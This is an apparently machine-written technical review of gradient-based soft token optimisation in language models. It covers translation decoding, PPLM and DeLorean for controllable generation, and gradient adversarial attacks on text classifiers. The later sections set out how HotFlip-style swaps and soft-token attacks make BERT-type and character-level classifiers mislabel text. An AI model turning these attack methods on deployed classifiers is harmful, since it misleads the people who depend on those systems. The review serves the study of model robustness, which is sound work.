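# Soft token optimisation in language models for controllable generation, adversarial text and reward-guided refinement

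## Soft tokens and how gradients move them

Soft token optimisation is a family of methods that use gradients to search over text. Language models read and write text as discrete units called tokens, which cannot change by small amounts. The methods therefore replace each token with a vector of real numbers, called a soft token, adjust the vectors step by step to raise a chosen score, and then convert them back into ordinary text. Researchers began applying the idea to machine translation in 2017. They have since used it to control the sentiment or content of generated text, to build inputs that make classifiers err, to search for prompts and, most recently, to improve a model's answer by following the gradient of a second model that grades answers. A difficulty in all of this work is that the final text can score quite differently from the optimised vectors.

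### From text to numbers

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) describes the tokenizer as the component that splits raw text into the units a model works with. A unit may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is the full list of units, and its size, V, is in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

A token is a position in the model's vocabulary of V entries. It can be written as a one-hot vector of V numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the token's position. The model also holds an embedding table with one row of d numbers for each vocabulary entry. A token's row is its embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the table looks up this row. Soft tokens depend on treating the lookup as a multiplication, because the multiplication also works for vectors that are not one-hot.

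The layers of the network turn the embeddings of a text into a hidden representation h, another vector. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out the remaining steps compactly. An unembedding matrix U converts h into V unnormalised scores, the logits z = Uh, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp(z_k)}$$

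These are the model's probabilities for the next token. To write a response, the model draws a token from them, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

A reward model is a network that gives a response a single quality score. Developers usually make one out of a language model. In *InstructGPT*, OpenAI's early instruction-following system, they removed the unembedding layer and put in its place a projection to one number, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) records. Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

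$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. A response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted chance of about 88% of winning the comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a reward of 2 on its own has no probabilistic meaning.

### Why a token has no gradient

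The gradient of a score lists, for every input number, how fast the score changes as that number changes. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for applying the chain rule backwards through a network, computes the whole list in one backward pass, and gradient ascent then moves every input a short distance in the direction that raises the score. (Minimising a loss is the same procedure with the sign reversed.)

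This procedure can't be applied directly to a token, because a token's position in the vocabulary is only a label. Tokens 4,001 and 4,002 may have unrelated meanings, and there is no token between them. Starting from logits and choosing the highest one (argmax) does not help either, because a small change in a logit almost never changes which one is highest. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) observe in *The Concrete Distribution* that the derivative of argmax is zero everywhere except at the points where the highest logit changes, where it is undefined.

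Exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, estimates a gradient without differentiating the score. It samples texts, and the resulting update makes the tokens of high-scoring ones more probable. The estimate is correct on average, but Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that its variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which makes the method slow when there are many options to choose from.

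### Three ways to soften a token

Replacing a discrete choice with a continuous variable, so that gradients exist, is a relaxation. For tokens, the opening is the multiplication by the embedding table. In place of a one-hot vector, feed in any probability distribution p over the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$\bar e = \sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j\, e_j$$

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to extend a classifier from tokens to distributions over tokens. When p puts all its weight on one token, the average is that token's ordinary embedding, so the extended model agrees with the original on real text. When p spreads its weight over several tokens, the extended model also scores inputs that no text produces.

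An optimiser can hold the soft token as the distribution p itself, as the logits z from which softmax computes p, or as a bare embedding that need not be an average of anything. Logits are convenient because any V real numbers are valid logits. Their gradient also has a readable form. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the averaged embedding, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_j} = p_j\; g\cdot(e_j-\bar e)$$

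A token's logit rises if its embedding lies further along g than the current average does, and the change is scaled by the token's probability, p_j. When one token has nearly all the probability, every entry of this gradient is close to zero, because that token's embedding is almost equal to the average and every other token's probability is tiny. The logits at that position therefore barely change. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which optimises the logits of a model's answer, found the same in practice and skips such positions to save computation.

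The bare embedding is much smaller. *VASAE* (2026), an interpretability paper, gives the dimensions of two widely studied models, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two more recent ones.

| Model | Numbers per position as logits or probabilities | Numbers per position as an embedding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 31 |
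| gpt-oss (both sizes) | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |

In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) abandoned vocabulary-sized vectors partly because they found them hard to fit on common graphics processors beyond 20 to 30 tokens. Memory seems to be less of a constraint now, since Wang and colleagues optimise logits for whole solutions to mathematics problems. However, nothing in the smaller representation that Kumar and colleagues used instead keeps the vector near a real token.

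### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, *bad*, *fine* and *good*, with one-dimensional embeddings −1, 0 and 1. The score of an embedding e is −(e − 0.5)², which is highest at e = 0.5. The optimiser has one position to fill and represents it with three logits, all initially zero.

Softmax gives each token probability 1/3, so the averaged embedding is 0 and the score is −0.25. The slope of the score there is −2(0 − 0.5) = 1. The formula above gives a gradient of 1/3 × (−1, 0, 1) with respect to the logits, so one step of size 1 produces the logits (−1/3, 0, 1/3). The table tracks the position for one more step.

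| Steps taken | Probabilities of *bad*, *fine*, *good* | Averaged embedding | Score of the soft token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.23, 0.32, 0.45 | 0.218 | −0.079 |
| 2 | 0.19, 0.29, 0.52 | 0.333 | −0.028 |

The same step affects the other two representations differently. Applying it directly to the probabilities gives (−2/3, 1/3, 4/3). These still add up to 1, but one is negative and another exceeds 1, so an optimiser that holds distributions needs some correction after every step. A bare embedding moves from 0 to 1, past the peak and onto *good*. If the score kept increasing in e, the embedding would continue beyond 1, to values that no mixture of the three tokens can produce.

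### The relaxation gap

The score has improved with every step so far, but the soft token still has to be turned back into text, an operation called discretisation. An equal mix of *fine* and *good* has the averaged embedding 0.5 and scores 0, the best possible score, while *fine* and *good* each score −0.25 alone. The relaxation gap is the difference between the score of the soft sequence and the score of the text obtained from it. Here it is 0.25, which cancels the whole apparent gain since the start.

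A soft token's score can differ from the average score of the tokens it blends because the model scores the average of their embeddings. The two would be equal if the score were linear in the embedding. Reward models and classifiers are nonlinear and were trained only on real tokens, so there is no guarantee that a blend's score is informative about the tokens in it.

The gradient did help the optimiser take probability away from *bad*, which scores −2.25. After the first step, the expected score of a token drawn at random from the distribution rises from −0.92 to −0.71. The slope at *bad* is 3, so a step size of 0.25 would move an embedding that started there to −0.25, where the nearest token is *fine*, which scores 2 points higher. In this example, the gradient is informative about large differences between tokens, but it fails near the maximum, where only points between tokens offer any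 further improvement.

Different rules for discretising can choose different tokens. After one step of the example, the most probable token is *good*, while the token whose embedding lies nearest to 0.218 is *fine*. Guo and colleagues sample tokens from the optimised distributions, test the resulting text on the classifier they are attacking, and sample again if it fails, since some samples fail even when the optimisation has succeeded. Kumar and colleagues move each vector to the nearest row of the embedding table after every gradient step. In preliminary experiments without this projection, most of their well-scoring solutions were garbled text. The relaxation gap therefore also appears at full scale, where text can lose fluency even when the optimised score is excellent.

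### Hard tokens forward, soft gradients backward

If the trouble is that the model scores blends, one remedy is to show it only real tokens and use the soft version solely for the gradient. The straight-through estimator does this. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave it that name and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed treating a hard threshold as the identity function during the backward pass. For tokens, Wang and colleagues write it as

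$$y = \text{onehot}(\arg\max_j z_j) + \text{softmax}(z/\tau) - \text{StopGrad}\big(\text{softmax}(z/\tau)\big)$$

StopGrad leaves a value unchanged but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. In the forward pass, the two softmax terms cancel and the model receives a one-hot vector. In the backward pass, only the middle term has a derivative, so the logits receive the gradient of the softmax. The temperature τ > 0 sets how sharply the softmax favours the largest logit.

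The scores now match the actual text, but the update directions are not quite right, because the derivative comes from a different function than the one that produced the score. In the same example with τ = 1 and the initial tie broken in favour of *fine*, the slope at *fine* is 1, and the first step makes *good* the top token, as before. But the model now evaluates *good* itself, where the slope is −1. The second step moves the logits back to about (−0.05, 0.07, −0.02), which makes *fine* the top token again, and the third step returns to *good*. The optimiser keeps alternating between two equally good tokens and never settles.

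Bengio and colleagues called the estimator clearly biased. They argued that it has the right sign through a single layer, but not necessarily through several. It still gave the lowest test error, 1.39%, of the methods they compared on recognising handwritten digits. Maddison and colleagues also acknowledged that it had worked well in experiments, but noted that nobody had shown it to be the gradient of any actual loss function.

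### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

Argmax and plain softmax are both deterministic, but an optimiser that aims for a distribution over texts, as the attack by Guo and colleagues does, needs to sample tokens and still obtain a gradient. The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the choice of token. For each vocabulary entry, it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes g = −ln(−ln u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then adds each g to that entry's log-probability and selects the entry with the largest total. The selected token has exactly the same distribution as one sampled directly from the original probabilities.

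All the randomness now sits in g, and the only obstacle left is the argmax. In 2016 Jang and colleagues and Maddison and colleagues independently replaced it with a softmax:

$$y_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp\big((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}$$

The result is a Gumbel-softmax sample, a differentiable approximation to a sampled token. Suppose the three tokens of the example are equally probable and the noise values are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4. At τ = 1 the sample is about (0.22, 0.50, 0.27), a blend of all three tokens. At τ = 0.1 it is about (0.0003, 0.997, 0.002), almost entirely the token *fine*. At τ = 10 it is nearly uniform.

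Lowering the temperature brings samples closer to discrete tokens but increases the variance of the gradients. Because of this trade-off, Jang and colleagues advise starting with a high temperature and lowering it gradually. High temperatures carry the risk shown in the example. Maddison and colleagues warn that if the relaxed variables can settle on intermediate values, optimisation may push them towards those values, leaving what they call an integrality gap when the system is discretised. They prove that for a choice among n options, the distribution has no peak in the interior if τ is at most 1/(n − 1). This bound is 0.11 for ten options and about 0.00002 for GPT-2's vocabulary, which is far too low to be a practical guide, and people working with language models set the temperature by trial and error.

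Jang and colleagues tested Gumbel-softmax by training a network to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, through layers of 20 hidden choices among ten options each. The error, a negative log-likelihood, was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with a straight-through version that passes the discrete choice forward, 61.8 with the plain straight-through estimator and 73.1 with the score-function estimator. Maddison and colleagues compared the relaxation with VIMCO, a stronger relative of the score-function estimator, on modelling images. VIMCO generally did better in linear models and the relaxation in nonlinear ones. These experiments make the relaxation credible, but they trained the weights of networks whose hidden choices had only a handful of options, so they are weak evidence of how well it works with a vocabulary of 100,000.

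### What the gradient changes, and what it needs

Soft tokens can form a model's input or its response. When they form the prompt or another input, the optimiser searches for text that makes the model behave in a certain way. The attack by Guo and colleagues, for example, searches for text that the model misclassifies. When they form the response, the prompt stays fixed and the optimiser edits the answer. The optimiser can also adjust hidden states, the vectors inside the network, instead of tokens. The model then finishes its computation from the altered state and samples words as usual, so the optimised vector does not have to be converted into a token, but there is also no optimised text to copy into another model.

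Editing a response also calls for a way to keep it fluent, and the usual one is to add the language model's own log-probability to the score. With soft tokens, each position plays two parts in that sum. It is an input for predicting later positions, and it is a target that earlier positions predict. Guo and colleagues compute the term for position i as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{ij}\,\log \pi(j \mid \bar e_1,\dots,\bar e_{i-1})$$

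where π(j | …) is the model's probability for token j given the soft tokens so far. Wang and colleagues decompose the resulting gradient at a position into the pull of the preceding text, the effect on the text that follows, and the derivative of the reward model's score, or reward gradient. A problem at the end of an answer can thus alter a token near its beginning, which ordinary generation from left to right does not allow. Other methods combine such terms into a single number called an energy and add random noise to each step, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics, to obtain varied samples.

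Computing these gradients requires access to the weights of every model that contributes to the score. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of each layer, which depend on the layer's weights and on its values for the current input. A service that returns only text or a label provides neither. Estimating the gradient from outside, by changing one number at a time, would take about 12.8 million evaluations for a single step on a 100-token response represented as Llama-3.1-8B logits. Wang and colleagues backpropagate through a language model and a reward model, and Guo and colleagues through a classifier, a language model and a model that measures similarity of meaning, though one network may fill more than one of these roles. Guo and colleagues can also reuse the result on a model whose weights they don't have. They optimise against a model they hold, then submit the sampled texts to the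 other model and need only its labels to see which succeed.

The models must also be compatible. Two models can use the same distribution over the vocabulary only if each entry stands for the same token in both, so Wang and colleagues require a shared vocabulary, though each model can apply its own embedding table. Passing a bare embedding between models requires identical embedding tables, because the second model receives the vector itself. Kumar and colleagues met this condition by retraining their RoBERTa-based classifier with the embeddings of GPT2-Large.

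## Decoding treated as continuous optimisation, 2017–2020

Decoding is the stage at which a trained model turns its probabilities into text. Translation systems of the mid-2010s mostly decoded from left to right. Greedy search appends the most probable next word, while beam search keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. Neither is certain to find the most probable translation. The probability of each word depends on every word before it, which rules out the exact search methods that work for simpler models. *Towards Decoding as Continuous Optimisation in Neural Machine Translation* (Hoang, Haffari and Cohn, 2017) replaced the search with gradient descent on soft tokens.

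Another reason to treat decoding as continuous optimisation was to combine models, which turned out to matter more than search errors. A model that generates text from left to right cannot use the words still to come. A second model could be trained to generate from right to left, but it is hard to search for a translation that is probable under both, because the first model scores each word given the words before it and the second scores each word given the words after it. No generation order suits both. A reverse model, which predicts the source sentence from the translation, can only score a complete translation. All these scores are easy to compute for a complete draft, which a sequence of soft tokens provides from the first step of optimisation.

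### Gradient descent on a translation

Hoang and colleagues fix a maximum length ℓ and give each position i a probability distribution over the vocabulary. They then minimise

$$Q = -\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{ij}\,\log \pi(j \mid x, \bar e_1,\dots,\bar e_{i-1})$$

where x is the source sentence. When every distribution is one-hot, Q is exactly the negative log-probability of a translation. Here the fluency term that later methods add to another score is the whole objective.

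Each distribution has to stay non-negative and sum to 1. Exponentiated gradient, an algorithm that Kivinen and Warmuth introduced in 1997, ensures this by multiplying instead of adding:

$$p_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{p_{ij}\,\exp(-\eta\,\partial Q/\partial p_{ij})}{\sum_{k} p_{ik}\,\exp(-\eta\,\partial Q/\partial p_{ik})}$$

The earlier example has a vocabulary of *bad*, *fine* and *good*, with embeddings −1, 0 and 1 and equal starting probabilities. The gradient of the score with respect to the probabilities is (−1, 0, 1). One multiplicative gradient-ascent step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which gives an averaged embedding of 0.575, close to the optimum of 0.5.

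Ordinary gradient descent on logits, the alternative, moved the average only to 0.218 with the same step size. A logit's gradient is scaled down by the token's own probability, whereas exponentiated gradient adds the full gradient to each log-probability. This probably explains part of Hoang and colleagues' result on Chinese–English translation, where exponentiated gradient converged in about 50 iterations and gave better translations than the softmax version, which took about 150. To get text back, they keep the iterate with the lowest Q and take the most probable word at each position.

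### What the translation experiments found

The table gives results in BLEU, which measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the gradient runs started from beam search output.

| Method | Chinese–English (BTEC) | German–English (TED talks) | German–English (WMT 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, left-to-right model | 38.02 | 23.95 | 26.69 |
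| Beam search, right-to-left model | 37.38 | 23.13 | 26.11 |
| Gradient, left-to-right model | 38.38 | 24.02 | 26.66 |
| Gradient, both directions | 39.13 | 24.72 | 27.34 |
| Gradient, with reverse translation model | 38.25 | 24.60 | 26.82 |

Gradient-based decoding hardly helps with a single model. In an earlier version of the work, *Decoding as Continuous Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2017), it lowered BLEU slightly in three of six tests, all translations out of English. The gains of 0.65 to 1.1 points come from adding the right-to-left model, even though it is the weaker model on its own.

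A simpler way to use a second model is to generate 100 candidates with beam search and rerank them by both models' scores. This also reached 27.34 on the WMT data. Starting the gradient-based search from the reranked output raised the score to 27.78, so the two methods seem to find somewhat different improvements. The gradient-based search was slow, averaging 3.1 seconds per sentence, against 0.07 for a beam of five and 0.02 for greedy search, though Hoang and colleagues had not optimised their code thoroughly.

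The relaxation gap was small. For most sentences, the soft translation and its discretised version had identical scores, and only a handful became much worse. However, the conditions were favourable, because the runs started near a good translation and the score was the translation model's own log-probability. Runs that started from uniform distributions gave far worse translations, and their results changed by about 10 BLEU points when the step size went from 50 to 400. The method therefore worked for improving a draft translation, but much less well for producing one from scratch.

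### Plug and Play Language Models

In open-ended generation, unlike translation, no source sentence determines most of the content, and users often want to control the topic or tone. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 without retraining it. They started from Bayes' rule, p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x). The language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text, and a small attribute model supplies p(a | x), the probability that the text has the desired attribute a.

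They tried two kinds of attribute model. For topics, they listed words such as "laboratory" and "telescope" and used the logarithm of the total probability GPT-2 gives those words as the next token, which needs no training. For sentiment, they trained a single-layer classifier, with about a thousand parameters per attribute, on GPT-2's hidden representations averaged over the text.

PPLM writes from left to right and alters GPT-2's memory of the text so far. In a transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, every layer stores two vectors for each token it has read, a key and a value, and later tokens draw on the earlier text only through these. Call the whole store H. To choose the next token, PPLM starts with a change ΔH of zero and updates it 3 to 10 times:

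$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here α is the step size and γ controls how strongly the gradient is normalised. GPT-2 then recomputes the next-token distribution from H + ΔH, PPLM samples a token, and the cycle repeats.

PPLM's sentiment classifier has to score a token that has not been sampled yet. Dathathri and colleagues considered REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax for this but rejected both because they would slow convergence. Instead, they feed GPT-2 a soft token, the average of the token embeddings weighted by the next-token distribution, and classify the result. PPLM uses soft tokens only for this one-step lookahead.

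Without some restraint, they warn, the text soon drifts into low-probability "adversarial or fooling examples". They use two restraints. The first is a penalty, added before taking the gradient, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and original next-token distributions, which measures how far apart the two are. The second acts at sampling, where the final distribution is proportional to

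$$\tilde p^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\, p^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

with p̃ the altered distribution, p the original and γ_gm between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose steering has raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1. At γ_gm = 0.9 the formula gives 0.063 before normalisation, so most of the steering survives.

### How much of the control came from the gradient?

PPLM can also generate ten texts and keep those the attribute model scores highest, a form of best-of-N sampling. Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient and the ranking separately. Human annotators judged whether each text matched the target and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

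| Variant | On topic | Topic fluency | Right sentiment | Sentiment fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the control came from the gradient. For sentiment, ranking alone did slightly better than the gradient alone and produced much more fluent text. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, since the topic experiments kept the best three texts of ten and the sentiment experiments kept only the best one. The rest seems to depend on how often GPT-2 produces the target unaided, because ranking can only select text that the model already writes some of the time. GPT-2 wrote negative text 34.8% of the time unaided, and ranking raised this to 54.8%, while the gradient raised it to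 only 37.8%. It wrote positive text just 3.7% of the time, which the gradient raised to 41.5% and ranking to 28.1%.

The combination was competitive with methods that had required far more training. In direct comparisons, 56% of PPLM's texts were on topic, against 50% for CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels for different kinds of text. CTRL led on sentiment by 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two texts out of 30. Its lead was much larger when measured with an independent sentiment classifier, at 96.6% against 78.8% for PPLM in the main experiment. Weighted decoding, which raises the probabilities of suitable next tokens directly, without gradients, scored 35.7% on topic against PPLM's 47.8%, and 18.9% on sentiment against 61.1%.

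Dathathri and colleagues also used the gradient to steer text away from toxicity. On prompts built to provoke racist output, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On prompts that only named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell for two of the three groups and rose from 8% to 10% for the other.

### Repetition, tuning and cost

The topic score rewards a listed word at every position, but readers want such words only occasionally. At the usual step size of 0.01, a passage about the potato, steered towards science, mentions researchers and reports. At 0.05 it repeats the word "experiment" over and over, which earns an excellent score but makes the text useless. Dathathri and colleagues reduced the problem by stopping the updates after 20 tokens and taking smaller steps where a listed word would be out of place.

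Other researchers found this balance hard to achieve. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reran the published code on the opening "The potato" with a military word list. At first, only one of three texts contained a military word. After tuning, all three did, but with no real connection to potatoes. Across 400 combinations of settings, the ones that made the text more fluent also tended to make it more repetitive. Steering with a list of 50 machine-learning terms did not produce text about machine learning, but opening with a sentence about training a model on a dataset did. These were small tests judged largely by eye, but they raise doubts about whether gradient steering is worthwhile, since changing the prompt takes almost no effort.

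PPLM is slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token when steering the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, compared with 0.060 seconds for the model alone. The GeDi method uses a smaller language model to compute the attribute's probability for every candidate token, and needs no gradients during generation. It took 0.095 seconds per token and gave slightly stronger control of sentiment than PPLM. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) reports that PPLM needed about 80 minutes to generate 50 samples with 30 updates per token.

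### DeLorean: working back from a known future

PPLM's gradient can change the next token but not tokens already generated, so PPLM is unsuitable for filling a gap in a story. Suppose Ray is making his daughter a swing before the gap, and after it he runs to her to make sure she is okay. The missing sentence has to follow from the first event and lead to the second. *Back to the Future* (Qin et al., 2020) presented DeLorean, which handles this with soft tokens held as logits.

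It begins by letting GPT-2 continue the opening X greedily for N tokens, and keeps the logits. A backward pass then adjusts them by gradient descent so that the known ending Z becomes more probable. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{n} \log \pi(z_n \mid X, \tilde Y, z_1,\dots,z_{n-1})$$

where Ỹ is the soft middle sentence. Through this loss, the ending can alter even the first word of the middle.

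The adjusted logits may no longer follow naturally from the opening, so a forward pass repairs them from left to right. At each position GPT-2 computes fresh logits from X and the soft tokens before that position, and DeLorean mixes the two sets:

$$\tilde y_n = \gamma\,\tilde y_n^{\text{forward}} + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde y_n^{\text{backward}}$$

The mixture goes back into GPT-2 as the input for the next position. In the gap-filling experiments γ was 0.88, which gives most of the weight to the preceding text. Qin and colleagues ran 20 rounds with 20 gradient updates in each backward pass, or 400 updates for a 15-token sentence. Each round produced one candidate, and they used BERT, which had been trained to predict whether one sentence follows another, to select the most coherent. Preliminary experiments showed that this ranking was essential.

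DeLorean was tested on ART, a collection of story openings and endings with the middle missing. Crowdworkers rated 100 examples for coherence, and their ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the middle sentence | Fits the opening | Fits the ending | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, best of 20 by the same ranking | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| DeLorean | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
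| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| Human | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

Comparing the first two rows is a fair test of the gradient, because both systems used the same ranker to choose from 20 candidates, and both had the ending placed before the opening as a hint. The gradient's benefit is modest and, as expected, appears mainly in how well the sentences fit the ending. When judges compared the two systems' sentences directly, they preferred DeLorean's in 27% of cases and the baseline's in 23%, and were neutral in the other half. They preferred DeLorean's sentences to human ones in 3% of cases.

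A second task changes an early event in a five-sentence story and asks for a new ending that stays close to the old one. The backward pass pulls the logits towards the original ending, and the forward pass pulls them towards whatever follows from the changed event. DeLorean's endings averaged 1.66 for coherence and 1.54 for closeness to the original. Ranked GPT-2 continuations were more coherent (1.8) but less close to the original (1.25). A GPT-2 model fine-tuned to reconstruct endings scored only 1.23 for coherence, having copied the original word for word in 84% of cases. The three-sentence endings were too long to optimise at once, so Qin and colleagues optimised one sentence at a time, which reduced the method's ability to revise earlier text in light of later text.

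### From the next token to the whole text

The choice of what to optimise determines which scores a method can use and how it gets back to words.

| | Hoang and colleagues | PPLM | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gradient changes | Distributions at all positions | Stored keys and values | Logits of a sentence |
| Gradient updates | About 35 per translation | 3 to 10 per token | 400 per 15-token sentence |
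| Can later text alter earlier words? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Return to text | Most probable word at each position | Ordinary sampling | Greedy choice, then ranking |

PPLM doesn't require discretising an optimised sequence or fixing the text's length in advance, but its attribute model has to evaluate unfinished text. In *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021) objected that properties such as formality or faithfulness to a source belong to whole sentences and are hard to define on a fragment. They also criticised left-to-right steering for relying on heuristics and tending to produce adversarial outputs. They returned to optimising distributions over the entire output with exponentiated gradient, using several constraint functions at once. COLD, which *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?*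 (2022) describes alongside DeLorean, instead treats generation as sampling from a distribution defined by an energy function.

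## Gradient attacks on text classifiers, 2018–2022

Text that fools the guiding classifier counts as a failure in PPLM, but researchers who test classifiers look for such text deliberately. They start with a text that a classifier labels correctly and use gradients to find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it.

### Why the meaning has to survive

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. If altering a text changes a classifier's output, the new output is wrong only if the correct label has stayed the same. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", for example, changes a sentiment classifier's output, but the new output is correct. The definition therefore depends on human readers. Guo and colleagues count an altered text as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and a typical person would not.

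Attackers can make changes to an image invisible by keeping the change to each pixel value small enough. Text has no comparable measure, since adding the single word *not* can reverse a sentence's meaning. Attack methods therefore rely on proxies for meaning, such as synonym lists, similarity between embeddings or the number of changed characters, and a high success rate means little if the proxy is poor. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies the same definition, in which an adversarial edit must preserve meaning, to large language models that classify text from a written instruction.

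### HotFlip's estimate of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018), the simplest gradient attack, keeps the text discrete rather than optimising soft tokens. It uses the gradient only to rank possible swaps.

Let J be the classifier's loss on the correct label, so that a higher J means a worse classification. Some position in the text holds token a, with embedding e_a, and g is the gradient of J with respect to that embedding. A first-order Taylor expansion treats J as a straight line around e_a, which gives the estimated effect of putting token b there instead:

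$$J(e_b)-J(e_a)\;\approx\; g\cdot(e_b-e_a)$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of one-hot vectors. A swap subtracts 1 from entry a and adds 1 to entry b, so the estimate is the derivative for entry b minus the derivative for entry a. Unlike the gradient for logits, the gradient for one-hot vectors has no factor p_j, so it doesn't vanish when every position holds a real token.

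One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient g at every position, which is enough to estimate the effect of every possible single-token swap. Computing these effects exactly for a 100-token text and a 30,522-token vocabulary would take about three million forward passes.

Suppose a classifier with one-dimensional embeddings is given "a decent film", whose correct label is positive. The embedding of *decent* is 0, and the loss as a function of the embedding e in that position is J(e) = 2 + e − e²/2. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated change in loss from replacing *decent* with another word equals that word's embedding.

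| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fair* | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.32 |
| *pleasant* | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| *superb* | 3 | +3 | −1.5 |

The estimate is good for *fair*. For *pleasant*, it has the right sign but is twice the correct size. It ranks *superb* first, although that swap would cut the loss from 2 to 0.5 and make the classifier more confident in the correct answer. The error here is e²/2, where e is the distance, so tripling the distance makes the error nine times as large.

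One common remedy is to use the estimates only to make a shortlist. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes prompt searches that take the swaps with the best estimates, run the model on a sample of them and keep whichever does best. In the example, this would find *pleasant*. The other common remedy is to consider only nearby tokens. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which searches for tokens that language models cannot repeat correctly, limits each step to the 32 nearest embeddings and computes the exact score for the best eight.

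Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, applied soft tokens to FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment. Their results suggest that the linear approximation holds only for small changes. It was accurate for changes up to about 3% of the distance to a typical paraphrase. Beyond that it predicted too large an effect, because an average of token embeddings cannot leave the region between them, while the linear estimate keeps growing. The estimate is still used because it takes little compute. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), for example, uses it to divide a reward model's score among the tokens of a response.

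### Characters were easy to attack and words were not

HotFlip makes several changes by recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the most promising sequences in a beam search. It handles insertions and deletions as a series of swaps that shift the remaining characters along.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier that sorted news articles into the four topics of the AG News dataset. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of articles. When the required confidence was 50%, the attack changed only 4.2% of the characters on average.

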